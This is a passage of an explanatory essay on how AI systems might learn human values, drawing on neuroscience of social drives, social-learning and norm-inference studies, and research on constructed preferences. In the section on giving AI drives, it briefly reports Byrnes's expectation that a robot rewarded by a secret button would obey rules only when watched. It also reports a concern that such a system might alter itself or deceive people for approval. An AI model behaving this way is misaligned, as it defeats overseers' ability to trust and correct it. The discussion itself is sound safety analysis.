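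*How are the following for "new, intuitively compelling insights"?* defends a similar view, that human values are the default result of applying a simple learning process to a somewhat complex reward function. It argues that this explains our values better than the idea that they are a fluke of evolutionary history, because a fluke could have produced almost anything. This is weak support, because the theory came after the facts and its supporters could have called any other set of human values the default too. A real test would require specifying which rewards a child starts with and predicting the values that follow.

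The choice of rewards matters because learned desires can fade. According to *Social drives 1*, a 2025 essay by the neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, a desire lasts only while it reflects a real pattern in a person's rewards. If biscuits were the only reward, the child would lose interest in the grandmother soon after she stopped baking, so something else must sustain the child's affection.

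### From spiders to sympathy

Byrnes (2026), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, divides the brain into two parts. The *steering subsystem*, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify, including the drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and amygdala, builds concepts from experience. Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn drives would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

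*Neuroscience of human social instincts* uses a fear of spiders as its simplest example. An inborn circuit reacts to small skittering things, so it also reacts to centipedes and misses a spider that keeps still. But people also shudder when somebody tells them there is a spider behind them. To explain this, the paper adds a *predictor*, which learns which thoughts go with the inborn reaction. In the simplest version, it learns from its errors as a model-free learner does, except that it predicts the inborn reaction instead of a reward. Once the thought of a spider predicts the reaction strongly enough, the thought alone can set it off.

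Someone may be daydreaming about a holiday when a spider runs across the wall. The inborn reaction also forces their attention onto the spider, which keeps the holiday from becoming frightening. Byrnes suggests that the predictor learns only while people attend to what is in front of them. If so, imagining spiders when none is present doesn't wear the fear away.

Another person's feelings are harder for inborn circuits to detect than a spider, but these circuits can respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. Byrnes proposes that when one of them fires, your attention leaves your own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second, and your brain's model of feelings settles on whatever fits the person you are looking at. If you are looking at Zoe and she looks stressed, a predictor that learned from your own stress now responds to hers. The steering subsystem receives the predictor's output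 together with the signal that a person is there, so it can treat the stress as Zoe's. This works only for feelings, because the steering subsystem has circuits that deal with stress or goosebumps but none that could use the information that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

The next step turns Zoe's apparent feeling into a reward for you. Byrnes describes this with diagrams, but it amounts roughly to

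$$\text{reward} = a \times f \times p$$

Here p is how pleased (positive) or displeased (negative) Zoe seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how much the encounter matters to you. If you like your boss and your neighbour equally but a is 3 for the boss and 1 for the neighbour, the boss's smile is three times as rewarding as the neighbour's. If f is −1 for someone, you find their pain pleasant.

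The circuit also fires strongly when someone looks you in the eye, and at that moment they are usually thinking about you. You therefore learn to want Zoe to be pleased with *you*, as well as pleased in general. *Social drives 1* names the four resulting kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
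| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems and the predictors, but much less confident about these social circuits. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, he says that nobody has yet found the groups of neurons that would represent friend and enemy, as far as he knows. Rats free trapped companions they are friendly with, which fits his account, but they may do so simply because they find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

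A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people also feel compassion for enemies. In a survey in Afghanistan, 65 per cent of respondents said they would save a surrendering fighter who had killed someone close to them. Byrnes replied that people can switch rapidly between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend, depending on what they attend to. He may be right, but if how someone sees another person can change from one second to the next and nobody can measure it, the theory can fit almost any reaction. Byrnes acknowledges the danger of inventing explanations afterwards, and he doubts that psychological experiments could settle the matter. For example, if people with stage fright looked at the audience's eyes more than others did, he could say that eye contact causes the fright, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding it. A more direct test would be to find the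 brain's inborn face detector and trace which cells it connects to.

### Whose wish it is to quit

On this account, approval motivates people even when nobody is watching, because imagining a friend's reaction is enough to trigger the reward. Someone saving for a car, for example, feels proud months before they can drive it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes goes further and claims that the desires people endorse on reflection are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols, while urges come mostly from the other inborn drives.

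If he is right, the smoker's wish to quit depends partly on whom the smoker admires, and it might weaken among friends who look down on people who fuss about their health. This complicates the case for siding with the reflective system against the impulsive one, because the reflective wish may be as much a product of the smoker's surroundings as the craving is. The wish is still the smoker's own, though, and smoking does the same damage to the lungs whoever the smoker's friends are.

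### Whether inherited differences show inborn values

Evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory treats the mind as too blank at birth. Twin and family studies find that genes account for a good part of the differences between people's values, and that genetic influence on behavioural traits tends to grow between childhood and adulthood. Miller would expect that influence to shrink if genes only set up some simple rewards and experience then took over. He adds that genes build hearts and retinas without scanning a finished one, so they shouldn't need to scan a brain to build a complicated motive.

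A circuit for fearing death would have to connect to the concept of death, and where that concept is located in the brain depends on what the person has learned. A heart doesn't have to connect to anything like that, so the comparison with hearts misses Turner's point.

The argument from twins turns on what heritability measures:

$$\text{heritability} = \frac{\text{variation due to genes}}{\text{total variation}}$$

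Suppose genes affect how good sweet things taste, and this contributes 4 units of variation to how much chocolate people eat. Among children, whose parents decide what they eat, differences between families might contribute another 12 units, so heritability is 4/16, or 0.25. Among adults, who buy their own food, other influences might contribute only 4 units, so heritability rises to 0.5. The genes' effect on taste hasn't changed, and none of them is specifically for chocolate. Byrnes explains the rise in heritability with age in much the same way. People with similar inborn rewards gradually build similar lives as they get the time and freedom to do so.

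Shard theory describes how genes influence values without specifying how much. It is therefore compatible with considerable heritability, which Turner and Pope's side of the exchange roughly guessed to be about 50 per cent. Miller's complaint is stronger against the theory's vagueness about the rewards themselves. Evolutionary psychologists ask what problem a motive solved for our ancestors, which could help identify the rewards a child is born with.

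### Babies and the hill

Experiments on infants might show more directly whether some social values are present early. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it back down. When the infants could reach for either the second or the third, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this as evidence that humans are born with the beginnings of a moral sense.

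*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports a much larger attempt to repeat the result, by 37 laboratories in the ManyBabies collaboration. They tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. In the version with a climber, 49 per cent chose the helper. When a lifeless object replaced the climber, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The first version included roughly 300 infants, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a rate near the original 93 per cent is very unlikely under these conditions.

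However, the conditions differed slightly because the infants watched a video instead of a live puppet show, according to PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* Some earlier replications had succeeded, and one apparent failure seemed to come from the characters' eyes pointing the wrong way.

We can't learn much about inborn drives from either result. A clear preference at six months could come from six months of being fed and comforted. The absence of a preference isn't strong evidence against Byrnes's account, because the circuit he proposes responds to the feelings of someone who already matters to the infant, and these characters were strangers. Ten-month-olds can infer how much a character values a goal, so some of these infants may have understood the scene without preferring one character.

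### Giving an AI system drives instead of values

Developers mostly give language models values by training them to copy what adults write and to give the answers adults prefer. Byrnes accepts that models trained this way show some of the behaviour that approval produces in people. He doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI, which is a disputed view, so he takes no position on whether this behaviour would last in more powerful models.

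The alternative is to give a system a few inborn signals and let it learn the rest. A simple reward button wouldn't be enough. If an owner secretly pressed one whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes expects the robot would come to want its owner to notice it following them, and would break them when unseen. The human drive for approval differs because a person's own thoughts can trigger it, including the thought of a friend finding out what they did.

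To copy this, a designer would seem to need access to the system's thoughts, which is the same problem as with the trees. Byrnes's account of the brain suggests a way around it that combines a crude detector, a predictor that learns from the detector, and control over when the predictor learns. But in his account of sympathy, the predictor has learned from a person's own feelings, and a system that never feels stress would have nothing comparable to learn from. It also wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human society. When a reader suggested that such a system might alter itself or deceive people to get more approval, Byrnes said he had strong concerns of the same kind.

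Copying adults' values into an AI system has an advantage over giving it human drives, because developers can compare the copy with the original. With drives, they would have to wait and see what values the system learned, and human upbringing doesn't produce reliable results. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* points out that one species produced both the Jains, whose religion forbids harming even insects, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan. The commenter argues from this that human values can't be mostly built in, so an AI system could learn them from examples. But the same variation means that a developer who reproduced human drives exactly could still get a system that values conquest.

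Unlike parents, developers could fix f above zero for everyone, so that no one's pain was ever rewarding. However, *Social drives 1* describes ways sympathy can go wrong even without enemies. Since a friend's suffering is unpleasant to see, people can feel better by looking away or by persuading themselves that the friend is fine. Sympathy also gives people some motive to slip a drug that cures unhappiness into a friend's drink against the friend's wishes, and Byrnes thinks they hold back mostly because they want approval.

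The drug can raise p because p measures how someone seems to feel rather than what they want. A smoker looks happier with a cigarette than without one, so a system guided only by sympathy might well offer one.

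## Learning values from a culture

A host in 1950 might have put out cigarettes for dinner guests, but few hosts would now. Human genes have hardly changed since, so inborn drives can't explain the difference. People learn much of what they value from those around them. They also use what they know about a group to guess what its members want.

### Starting from the group

Suppose five colleagues from the same town each order lunch once, and all five choose the spicy soup over the mild one. An observer thinks that either 90 per cent of people in that town prefer spicy soup or only 10 per cent do, and starts out undecided. As in the smoker example, people choose what they prefer 73 per cent of the time. After the five lunches, the observer is 98 per cent sure that most of the town likes spicy soup. When a sixth person from the town joins the office, the observer's credence that she prefers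 it is

$$0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.88$$

before she has ordered anything. This is a *hierarchical* model, because the observer learns about the group and its members together. The group supplies the prior, and the newcomer's own choices then update it.

| Newcomer's orders | Credence that she prefers spicy, ignoring her town | Credence that she prefers spicy, using her town |
|---|---|---|
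| None | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Spicy once | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Mild once | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Mild twice | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Mild three times | 0.05 | 0.27 |

If she is typical, the observer learns as much from a single order as it would have from three without information about the group. If she prefers mild soup, the observer still thinks it slightly more likely that she doesn't, even after she has ordered it twice. An assistant that ordered for her might never see the choices that would correct this mistake.

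Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, give two reasons why knowing someone's group helps social learners. Some groups, such as hobby clubs, form around a shared preference, and in others people grow more alike because they want to fit in. In their first experiment, participants earned more for one colour of gem than for another. They watched two simulated characters, one that always took yellow gems and one that always took purple. The gems' colours then disappeared, and participants saw only which path each character took. They followed the character who shared their preference on 126 of 144 paths.

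In later experiments, participants also met characters whose choices they had never seen and had to judge them by visible signs of group membership. Taylor-Davies and colleagues report that people took account of what those signs meant in the task, and that simpler rules, such as copying one's own group, could not explain their behavior. This is good evidence that people can use group membership sensibly when a game gives them the information they need, but outside the laboratory an observer may have only a stereotype to rely on.

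### Copying an action, adopting a value, inferring a reason

A new employee who notices that her colleagues go outside to smoke after every meeting could learn from them in three ways. She could copy them and smoke too, she could come to value smoking herself, or she could work out that they discuss what the boss really meant out there, and join them without smoking. *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* makes a similar distinction, and argues that people learn so well from one another because they can switch between these methods and combine their results.

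Albert Bandura and colleagues had children watch an adult who attacked a doll and was neither rewarded nor punished for it. The children were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had not watched an adult. *On the origin of the reward function* asks whether such children have acquired a new incentive or are just copying movements automatically, which is hard to tell from their behaviour.

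Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared three explanations of imitation in two experiments with 24 and 44 people. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won more often. Between choices, they saw which symbol another player picked, but not whether it won. The first explanation is that the other player's choice briefly nudges the participant's next decision. The second is that the participant infers what the other player values, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The third is that the participant treats the choice as a small win of their own and raises the symbol's value, as a model-free learner would after a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, seeing the choice would raise a value of 0.4 to 0.46, where it would stay until something else changed it.

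This last model fitted best when the other player usually picked the better symbol, a result that held in data from 302 other people. The effect lasted for more than one choice, longer than a brief nudge would have. When the other player usually picked the worse symbol, participants behaved as if they were ignoring that player. Najar and colleagues suggest that people trust a player who often agrees with them. That would work in this game, but it would also lead people to trust those who share their mistakes.

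The researchers conclude that people may adopt others' preferences as their own, but the experiments support a weaker claim. As the researchers acknowledge, choices this simple can't distinguish a change in what someone values from a lasting change in what they tend to pick. The values were also only estimates of which symbol paid, and participants probably stopped caring about the symbols once the payments stopped.

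People infer the hidden reasons for others' behaviour when that helps them. In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022), 682 people searched a virtual field for a moving spot that earned points. Players could see one another move but not who was scoring. Those who played alone scored 17 per cent of the time on average, while those in groups of six scored 23 per cent of the time. Simulated players that copied others at random, or drifted towards the middle of the group, benefited less from being in a group. Those that inferred that anyone who stopped had probably found the spot benefited at least as much as people did.

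Players might have been following a fixed rule of copying whoever stops, so Hawkins and colleagues ran another experiment with different controls, in which successful players spun in place instead of stopping. Larger groups still did better, though less clearly when the scores were noisy.

Everyone in that game wanted the same thing, but in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2024), each player in a group of four had a different map of rewards. The maps correlated at 0.6, so a good area for one player was usually good for the others, but the best square differed. Players could see the rewards the others received. They tended to search near a square where someone else had received a high reward, more often next to it than on it. The best-fitting model treated other people's results as evidence about a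 player's own rewards, but noisier than the player's own results. When the correlation dropped to 0.1, a model that ignored the others best described most players.

An assistant could use the tastes of a user's neighbours in the same way, as weak evidence that it drops if the user turns out to be different. But people in the first version relied on others less than they should have, so an assistant that copied them exactly would make the same mistake.

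Watching others also takes time. In a study from July 2026, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, had people look for an amulet that only one of several wizards held. Each step cost a player 3 points, asking a wizard cost 5, and watching another character take a step cost 1. In their model, a player imagines each goal i that the other character might have and works out the expected cost of watching:

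$$Q_{\text{watch}} = \sum_i p_i\,(T_i + C_i)$$

Here p is the probability of that goal, T is the number of steps the player would have to watch, and C is the cost of the remaining search.

Suppose the player would lose 40 points by searching alone. If the character needs the same amulet, five steps of watching would reduce the loss from searching to 20 points, for a total loss of 25. If it doesn't, the player would waste four steps and still face the full search, for a total loss of 44. With a 70 per cent chance that the character needs the amulet, a player who watches loses 30.7 points on average, so watching is worthwhile. With a 10 per cent chance, the average loss is 42.1 points, and the player should start searching.

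Across four experiments, the model's agreement with how long people watched was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Versions that left out either the reasoning about goals or the weighing of costs scored 0.21 or less. Participants sometimes watched a novice instead of an expert when the novice stood beside one of only a few wizards and would soon reveal something. They also watched more than the model predicted, perhaps from curiosity or caution. Common rules such as "copy the expert" may therefore summarize what usually works. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) supports this with six experiments on 1,941 people, who changed whom they learned from based on the rewards this had brought them.

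What would help the smoker quit depends on which of these kinds of learning led to the habit. If they smoke only because everyone goes outside after meetings, a new job might be enough. If they go for the conversation, they need another place to talk. But if they have come to value cigarettes, neither change is likely to help much.

### Rules people follow whatever they want

Smokers who stand outside an office in the rain are following a *norm*, a shared rule about what one should do, upheld by expectation and by *sanctions* such as scolding or praise. An observer who didn't know about the norm might conclude that they like rain. A norm differs from an individual's preference because it can make people with very different preferences behave alike, and because other people object when someone breaks it.

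Both facts help an observer recognise a norm. Suppose that half of the people in a village would pick an apple from a neighbour's tree if there were no rule against it, and 10 per cent would if there were a rule. Suppose also that neighbours would scold 60 per cent of the pickers if there were a rule, and 1 per cent if there were none.

| What the observer sees | Effect on the odds that there is a rule |
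|---|---|
| One person walks past the tree | Multiplied by 1.8 |
| Five people walk past | Multiplied by 19 |
| Someone takes an apple and a neighbour scolds them | Multiplied by 12 |
| Someone takes an apple and nobody objects | Divided by 12 |

One person who walks past the apples may just dislike them, but five people who walk past are unlikely to all dislike apples. When someone takes an apple, that can be evidence for or against a rule that forbids it, depending on what the neighbours do.

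Young children infer norms from much less. In 2016, Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported that three-year-olds who had seen an adult do something once with an object protested when a puppet did it differently, although nobody had mentioned a rule. But children don't treat every action this way. *Is It Personal or Is It Social?* (2024) found that American and Chinese preschoolers relied on both the kind of action and statistical evidence to decide whether an action reflected one person or a shared practice. The influence of evidence and of culture varied with the kind of action.

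Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built simulated agents that learn norms by assuming that everyone else follows the same ones. The agents gather apples beside a river that slowly gets dirty. Each agent chooses actions by

$$\text{value} = \text{own reward} - \sum_{\text{norms broken}} P(\text{norm}) \times \text{cost of breaking it}$$

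so the agent's desires and the group's rules stay separate. A newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms, such as leaving apples on other agents' land alone and cleaning the river when it got too dirty. From 68 possible rules, it learned most of the five within 300 steps, while methods based on trial and error need millions.

The newcomer also learned many rules that nobody followed. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real norms, but these made up only about a third of the rules it believed in. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidence. For example, the others kept the river from getting very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone walk about beside a very dirty river and concluded that this was forbidden. It was unsure about a real norm that farmers should pay cleaners, because farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner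 to hand over the apples. It didn't make allowances, as people do, for someone who tries to keep a promise and fails.

When agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them, the ban on taking too many apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps, because fewer agents had each duty and newcomers saw it performed less often.

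The learner can do all this because it assumes that everyone wants apples, so it looks for a reason when someone passes one up. With real people, the observer often doesn't know what they would do without a rule. Someone who never drinks at office parties may dislike alcohol, or may be obeying a religious rule that they sometimes wish they could break. An observer who sees them only at those parties can't tell which.

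### What pointless rules are good for

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also grouped three agents that started with no knowledge of any norms. The agents converged on a shared set of norms, many of them useless. Each agent was designed to favor obeying any rule it believed existed, and its obedience convinced the others that the rule did exist. A harmful rule could survive in the same way. These experiments had no sanctions, so they show how a group can agree on its rules, but not how it deals with members who don't care about them.

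Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) that pointless rules, which they call *silly rules*, help people learn whether a community enforces its rules at all. A newcomer might wait years to see how neighbours respond to a theft, but can see within a week how they respond to someone who wears the wrong hat. In their model, groups with silly rules coped better when members' confidence in enforcement was shaken. This holds only if the people who object to the hat are also willing to confront a thief, and if the hat rule takes little effort to follow.

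A hat can matter in a culture even if nobody likes it. An AI system that looked only for preferences would wrongly infer that its user likes hats, and might buy the user another one.

Norms can also survive when most people privately dislike them. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students thought the average student was more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they were. The students had inferred one another's attitudes from public behavior. An observer that learned a group-level prior from the same behavior would also overestimate how comfortable nearly all of them were with heavy drinking.

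### Learning how generous a group is

In 2025, Nigini Oliveira and colleagues tested whether an AI system could learn a group's values by inverse reinforcement learning. They recruited 190 adults in the United States who identified as white and 110 who identified as Latino. Each played a version of Overcooked, delivering onion soup for points. A second player, in fact a computer program, had to walk further for its onions and asked for help. Participants could give it onions, but they then delivered less soup themselves.

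The Latino group gave away more on average than the white group. An agent that learned its reward function from the Latino group's play also gave away more than one that learned from the white group's play. The difference between the agents carried over to a new situation, in which they could donate money to someone in need.

This shows that a system can learn a difference between two groups and apply it elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that what the system learned is a group's values. People may have given onions away because they cared about the other player, because they thought one ought to help, or because researchers were watching, and the same reward function would fit all three motives. The sample also covers only two broad groups in one country, playing one game. And an agent that learns from a group's average learns nothing about the members who differ from it, so a generous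 person in the less generous group would get an assistant that gives away less than they would want.

### Doing without values

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues reject the whole project of inferring values. In their theory, people mostly choose by asking, usually without noticing, what a person like them does in a situation like this, rather than by maximising a reward. Their brains complete the pattern from what they have seen and heard, and sanctions keep the patterns in place. On this account, someone can tell rude jokes in a pub and none at a funeral without needing two reward functions or one very complicated one.

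On this view, an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting and respond when people object, without needing a theory of what they want underneath. One advantage is that the people affected by an assistant can often agree on how it should behave in a particular setting, such as a hospital, even if they never agree on values. The approach also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward function, because it doesn't require that division.

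But the smoker's colleagues all smoke after meetings, so lighting up is what a person like the smoker does in a situation like that. Leibo and colleagues could answer that helping people quit is what a good assistant does. But societies had to reach that view first, and they did so partly because people said they wished they could stop. In 1950, an assistant that followed only established patterns would have offered people cigarettes. Leibo and colleagues also have to explain why players in the experiment by Witt and colleagues stopped following others when their own rewards differed from those of the others. They could say that the players had learned a pattern for such cases, but it is simpler to suppose that each player was trying to increase a reward.

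### A record of people's mistakes

Cultures also record which choices people tend to regret. Many countries let someone who buys from a door-to-door seller cancel within a few days. This *cooling-off period* is based on the assumption that the buyer's later decision is a better guide to what they want than the earlier one, which is a normative assumption of the kind that behaviour can't supply.

*Commitment devices*, which people use to restrict their own future choices, are also evidence about what individuals want. In a 2010 study, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose unless they passed a nicotine test six months later. About 11 per cent signed up, and smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't. Signing up suggests that a smoker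 wants to quit, since a contented smoker would have little reason to risk the money. Refusing is much weaker evidence that a smoker is content, because someone who wants to quit may expect to fail the test.

This record is useful but unreliable. There are proverbs against both haste and hesitation, so an observer can't tell from them which of the two a particular person is guilty of. Laws can reflect lobbying or prejudice. For a long time, many countries' laws treated homosexuality as something to punish or cure, and a system that learned about human error from those laws would have learned to correct people who weren't making a mistake.

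Language models learn much of this record, including its contradictions, from text that doesn't represent all cultures equally. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. When people began to write about their favourite food or holiday, the model tended to suggest pizza or Christmas. This is the same error as in the example of the newcomer's soup, with the wrong culture used as the prior. People who accept the suggestions produce more text that appears to support that prior.

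The skew also depends on the language of the prompt. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang (2025) asked GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE the same questions in English and Chinese. In Chinese, both models put more weight on relationships with other people, and on context when explaining what someone did. So a smoker who asked for advice in Chinese might hear more about their surroundings, such as the office, and less about willpower than if they had asked in English.

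Telling a model which culture its user comes from may not work as intended, and a national average would still mislead it about users who dissent from the majority. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that language models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed with the format of the questions. Agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict agreement on others, and models told to take a culture's perspective behaved erratically. A developer who wanted to know how well an assistant understood people in Lagos would do better to have people there use it than to give the assistant a questionnaire about Nigeria.

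## Whether there are settled preferences to find

People, like language models, give different answers when the format of a question changes. Most preference-learning methods treat these differences as errors around a fixed reward function that the person already had. Psychologists who study *constructed preferences* doubt that this function always exists. They think people often work out what they prefer only when they have to choose or answer, and that the question affects the result.

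Suppose a shopper sees a high number and then says she would pay $50 for a keyboard. If her answer is biased, she already valued the keyboard at $30 and would have said so without the number. If her preference has changed, she valued it at $30 last year and values it at $50 now, and both answers were right when she gave them. If her preference is constructed, she knew only that $10 would be cheap and $60 too much, and the number determined where in that range her answer fell. Hiding the number wouldn't reveal a true price in that case, because something else, such as the price of the last thing she bought, would have determined her answer instead.

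### Two bets and two answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, bet A had an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150, for an average gain of 385 points. Bet B had a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100, for an average gain of 386.

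Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who had chosen bet B over bet A three times out of three. When asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he named 500, 650 and 550 points for A, and 400 points each time for B. An observer would conclude from his choices that he preferred B, but from his prices that he preferred A.

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets and later named selling prices for them. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students asked a higher price for the riskier one. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money and had two chances to reconsider. When they had chosen the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one 56 per cent of the time, while the opposite reversal occurred 11 per cent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that random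 slips alone couldn't explain this pattern, so noisy rationality can't explain it either.

Some researchers think that someone who sets a price on a bet starts from the amount to win and doesn't reduce it enough for the risk. Someone who chooses between two bets has no such starting point and pays more attention to the chances of winning.

The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed some answers after a little persuasion. Three did so only after hearing how a trader could exploit them. With the prices above, a student would buy A for 550 points, swap it for B, and sell B back for 400, losing 150 points each cycle. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

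The effect has held up. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) repeated the study in Las Vegas in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, and the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the effect in 1979 but found it again. But the bets in each pair were nearly equal in value, so an assistant that picked the wrong one for someone would do little harm.

### An arbitrary first price

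Prices can vary much more than this. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes the experiment with social security numbers that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. Fifty-five business students said whether they would buy each of six products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay for each, knowing they might really have to buy. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

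Ariely and colleagues suggest that the first answer is partly arbitrary and later answers follow from it. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average wine will pay more for a rare one. If she remembers her earlier choices and sticks to them, her purchases will look as orderly as if she had known her preferences from the start. An observer who watched only her could not tell that her first answer was partly arbitrary, which the researchers discovered by comparing people who had started from different numbers.

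Lack of experience with the product doesn't explain the effect. In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second tone. Most then considered whether they would hear it again for a given payment, which was 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. Those who had considered 10 cents later asked for an average of 40 cents per sound, while those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. The gap hadn't closed after nine rounds. Both groups sensibly asked for more when the sound was longer.

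Ninety students then did a version with larger payments, using their own social security numbers. Those with higher numbers asked for $5.76 on average and the others for $3.55. But when they ranked the noise among eleven annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the number made no detectable difference. The number seems to have affected the price they put on their dislike, but not how much they disliked the noise.

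*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, argues that people may not even know whether a familiar experience is pleasant. Students who had first considered paying to hear a professor read poetry then offered money to hear it, while those who had first considered being paid to listen wanted payment.

Later studies have found weaker effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported that random numbers hardly affected what people would pay for ordinary goods. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant tone and found a much smaller effect than the original study had. The prices people give are probably less arbitrary than the keyboard experiment suggests.

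### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Preferences may also form after a choice. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. Participants then held the chosen photograph and explained their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed about 13 per cent of these switches at once, and at most 26 per cent counting suspicions they mentioned later. One participant praised the earrings of the woman in the switched photograph, although the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

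The participants may still have liked one face slightly more when they chose, and then forgotten which. But in a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, people who had been given the photograph they had rejected tended to pick that face when they chose again, so the trick seems to have affected what they preferred.

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) argues that this habit of mind is useful. Cushman uses *rationalisation* to mean making up the beliefs and desires that would have made a past action sensible, and then adopting them. For example, an infant who crawls to a high edge pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then explains this by concluding that heights are dangerous and that it wants to avoid them, the explanation is false, but the belief is true and the desire is helpful. Instincts, habits and customs contain information about what has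 worked before, and rationalisation makes that information available for planning.

Rationalisation is roughly inverse planning that people apply to themselves, so an observer who wrongly thinks a desire caused a reflex may later turn out to be right, because the actor has made the same mistake and adopted the desire. But the adopted desire is only as good as the reflex or habit it came from. A smoker who lights up without thinking and concludes "I must really enjoy this" has turned a habit into a reason to continue. Cushman accepts that rationalisation sometimes does harm, and claims only that it helps on average.

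In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford disputes how common rationalisation is. One classic experiment does have a serious flaw. People rate a toaster and a radio about equally, choose one, and then rate the chosen one higher than before. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this can happen even if people's preferences stay the same, because the choice reveals which item they already preferred. Suppose someone really values the toaster at 6 and the radio at 5, but carelessly rates both at 5.5. They will probably choose the toaster, and more careful ratings afterwards will move towards 6 and 5.

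An experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, which Cushman cites, avoids this problem. The researchers tricked people into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. They hadn't really made a choice, so it couldn't have revealed a preference they already had.

Other replies to Cushman accept that people rationalise but question how it benefits them. If he is right, people who rationalise more should make better plans, but he provides little evidence of this. Rationalisation may instead help people by making them predictable, since others prefer partners who act in line with what they said and did before.

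### Putting conflicting preferences together

Armstrong accepts that people's preferences are incomplete and contradict one another. He therefore proposes to build a reward function for a person instead of discovering one. The raw material is what he calls *partial preferences*, which are comparisons in a person's own thinking between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. An AI system would find these comparisons and their strengths, group similar ones, extend each group to new situations, and add them up:

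$$U = \sum_i w_i\, u_i$$

Here u is how well an outcome satisfies one group of preferences, and w is that group's weight. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these raise or lower the weights.

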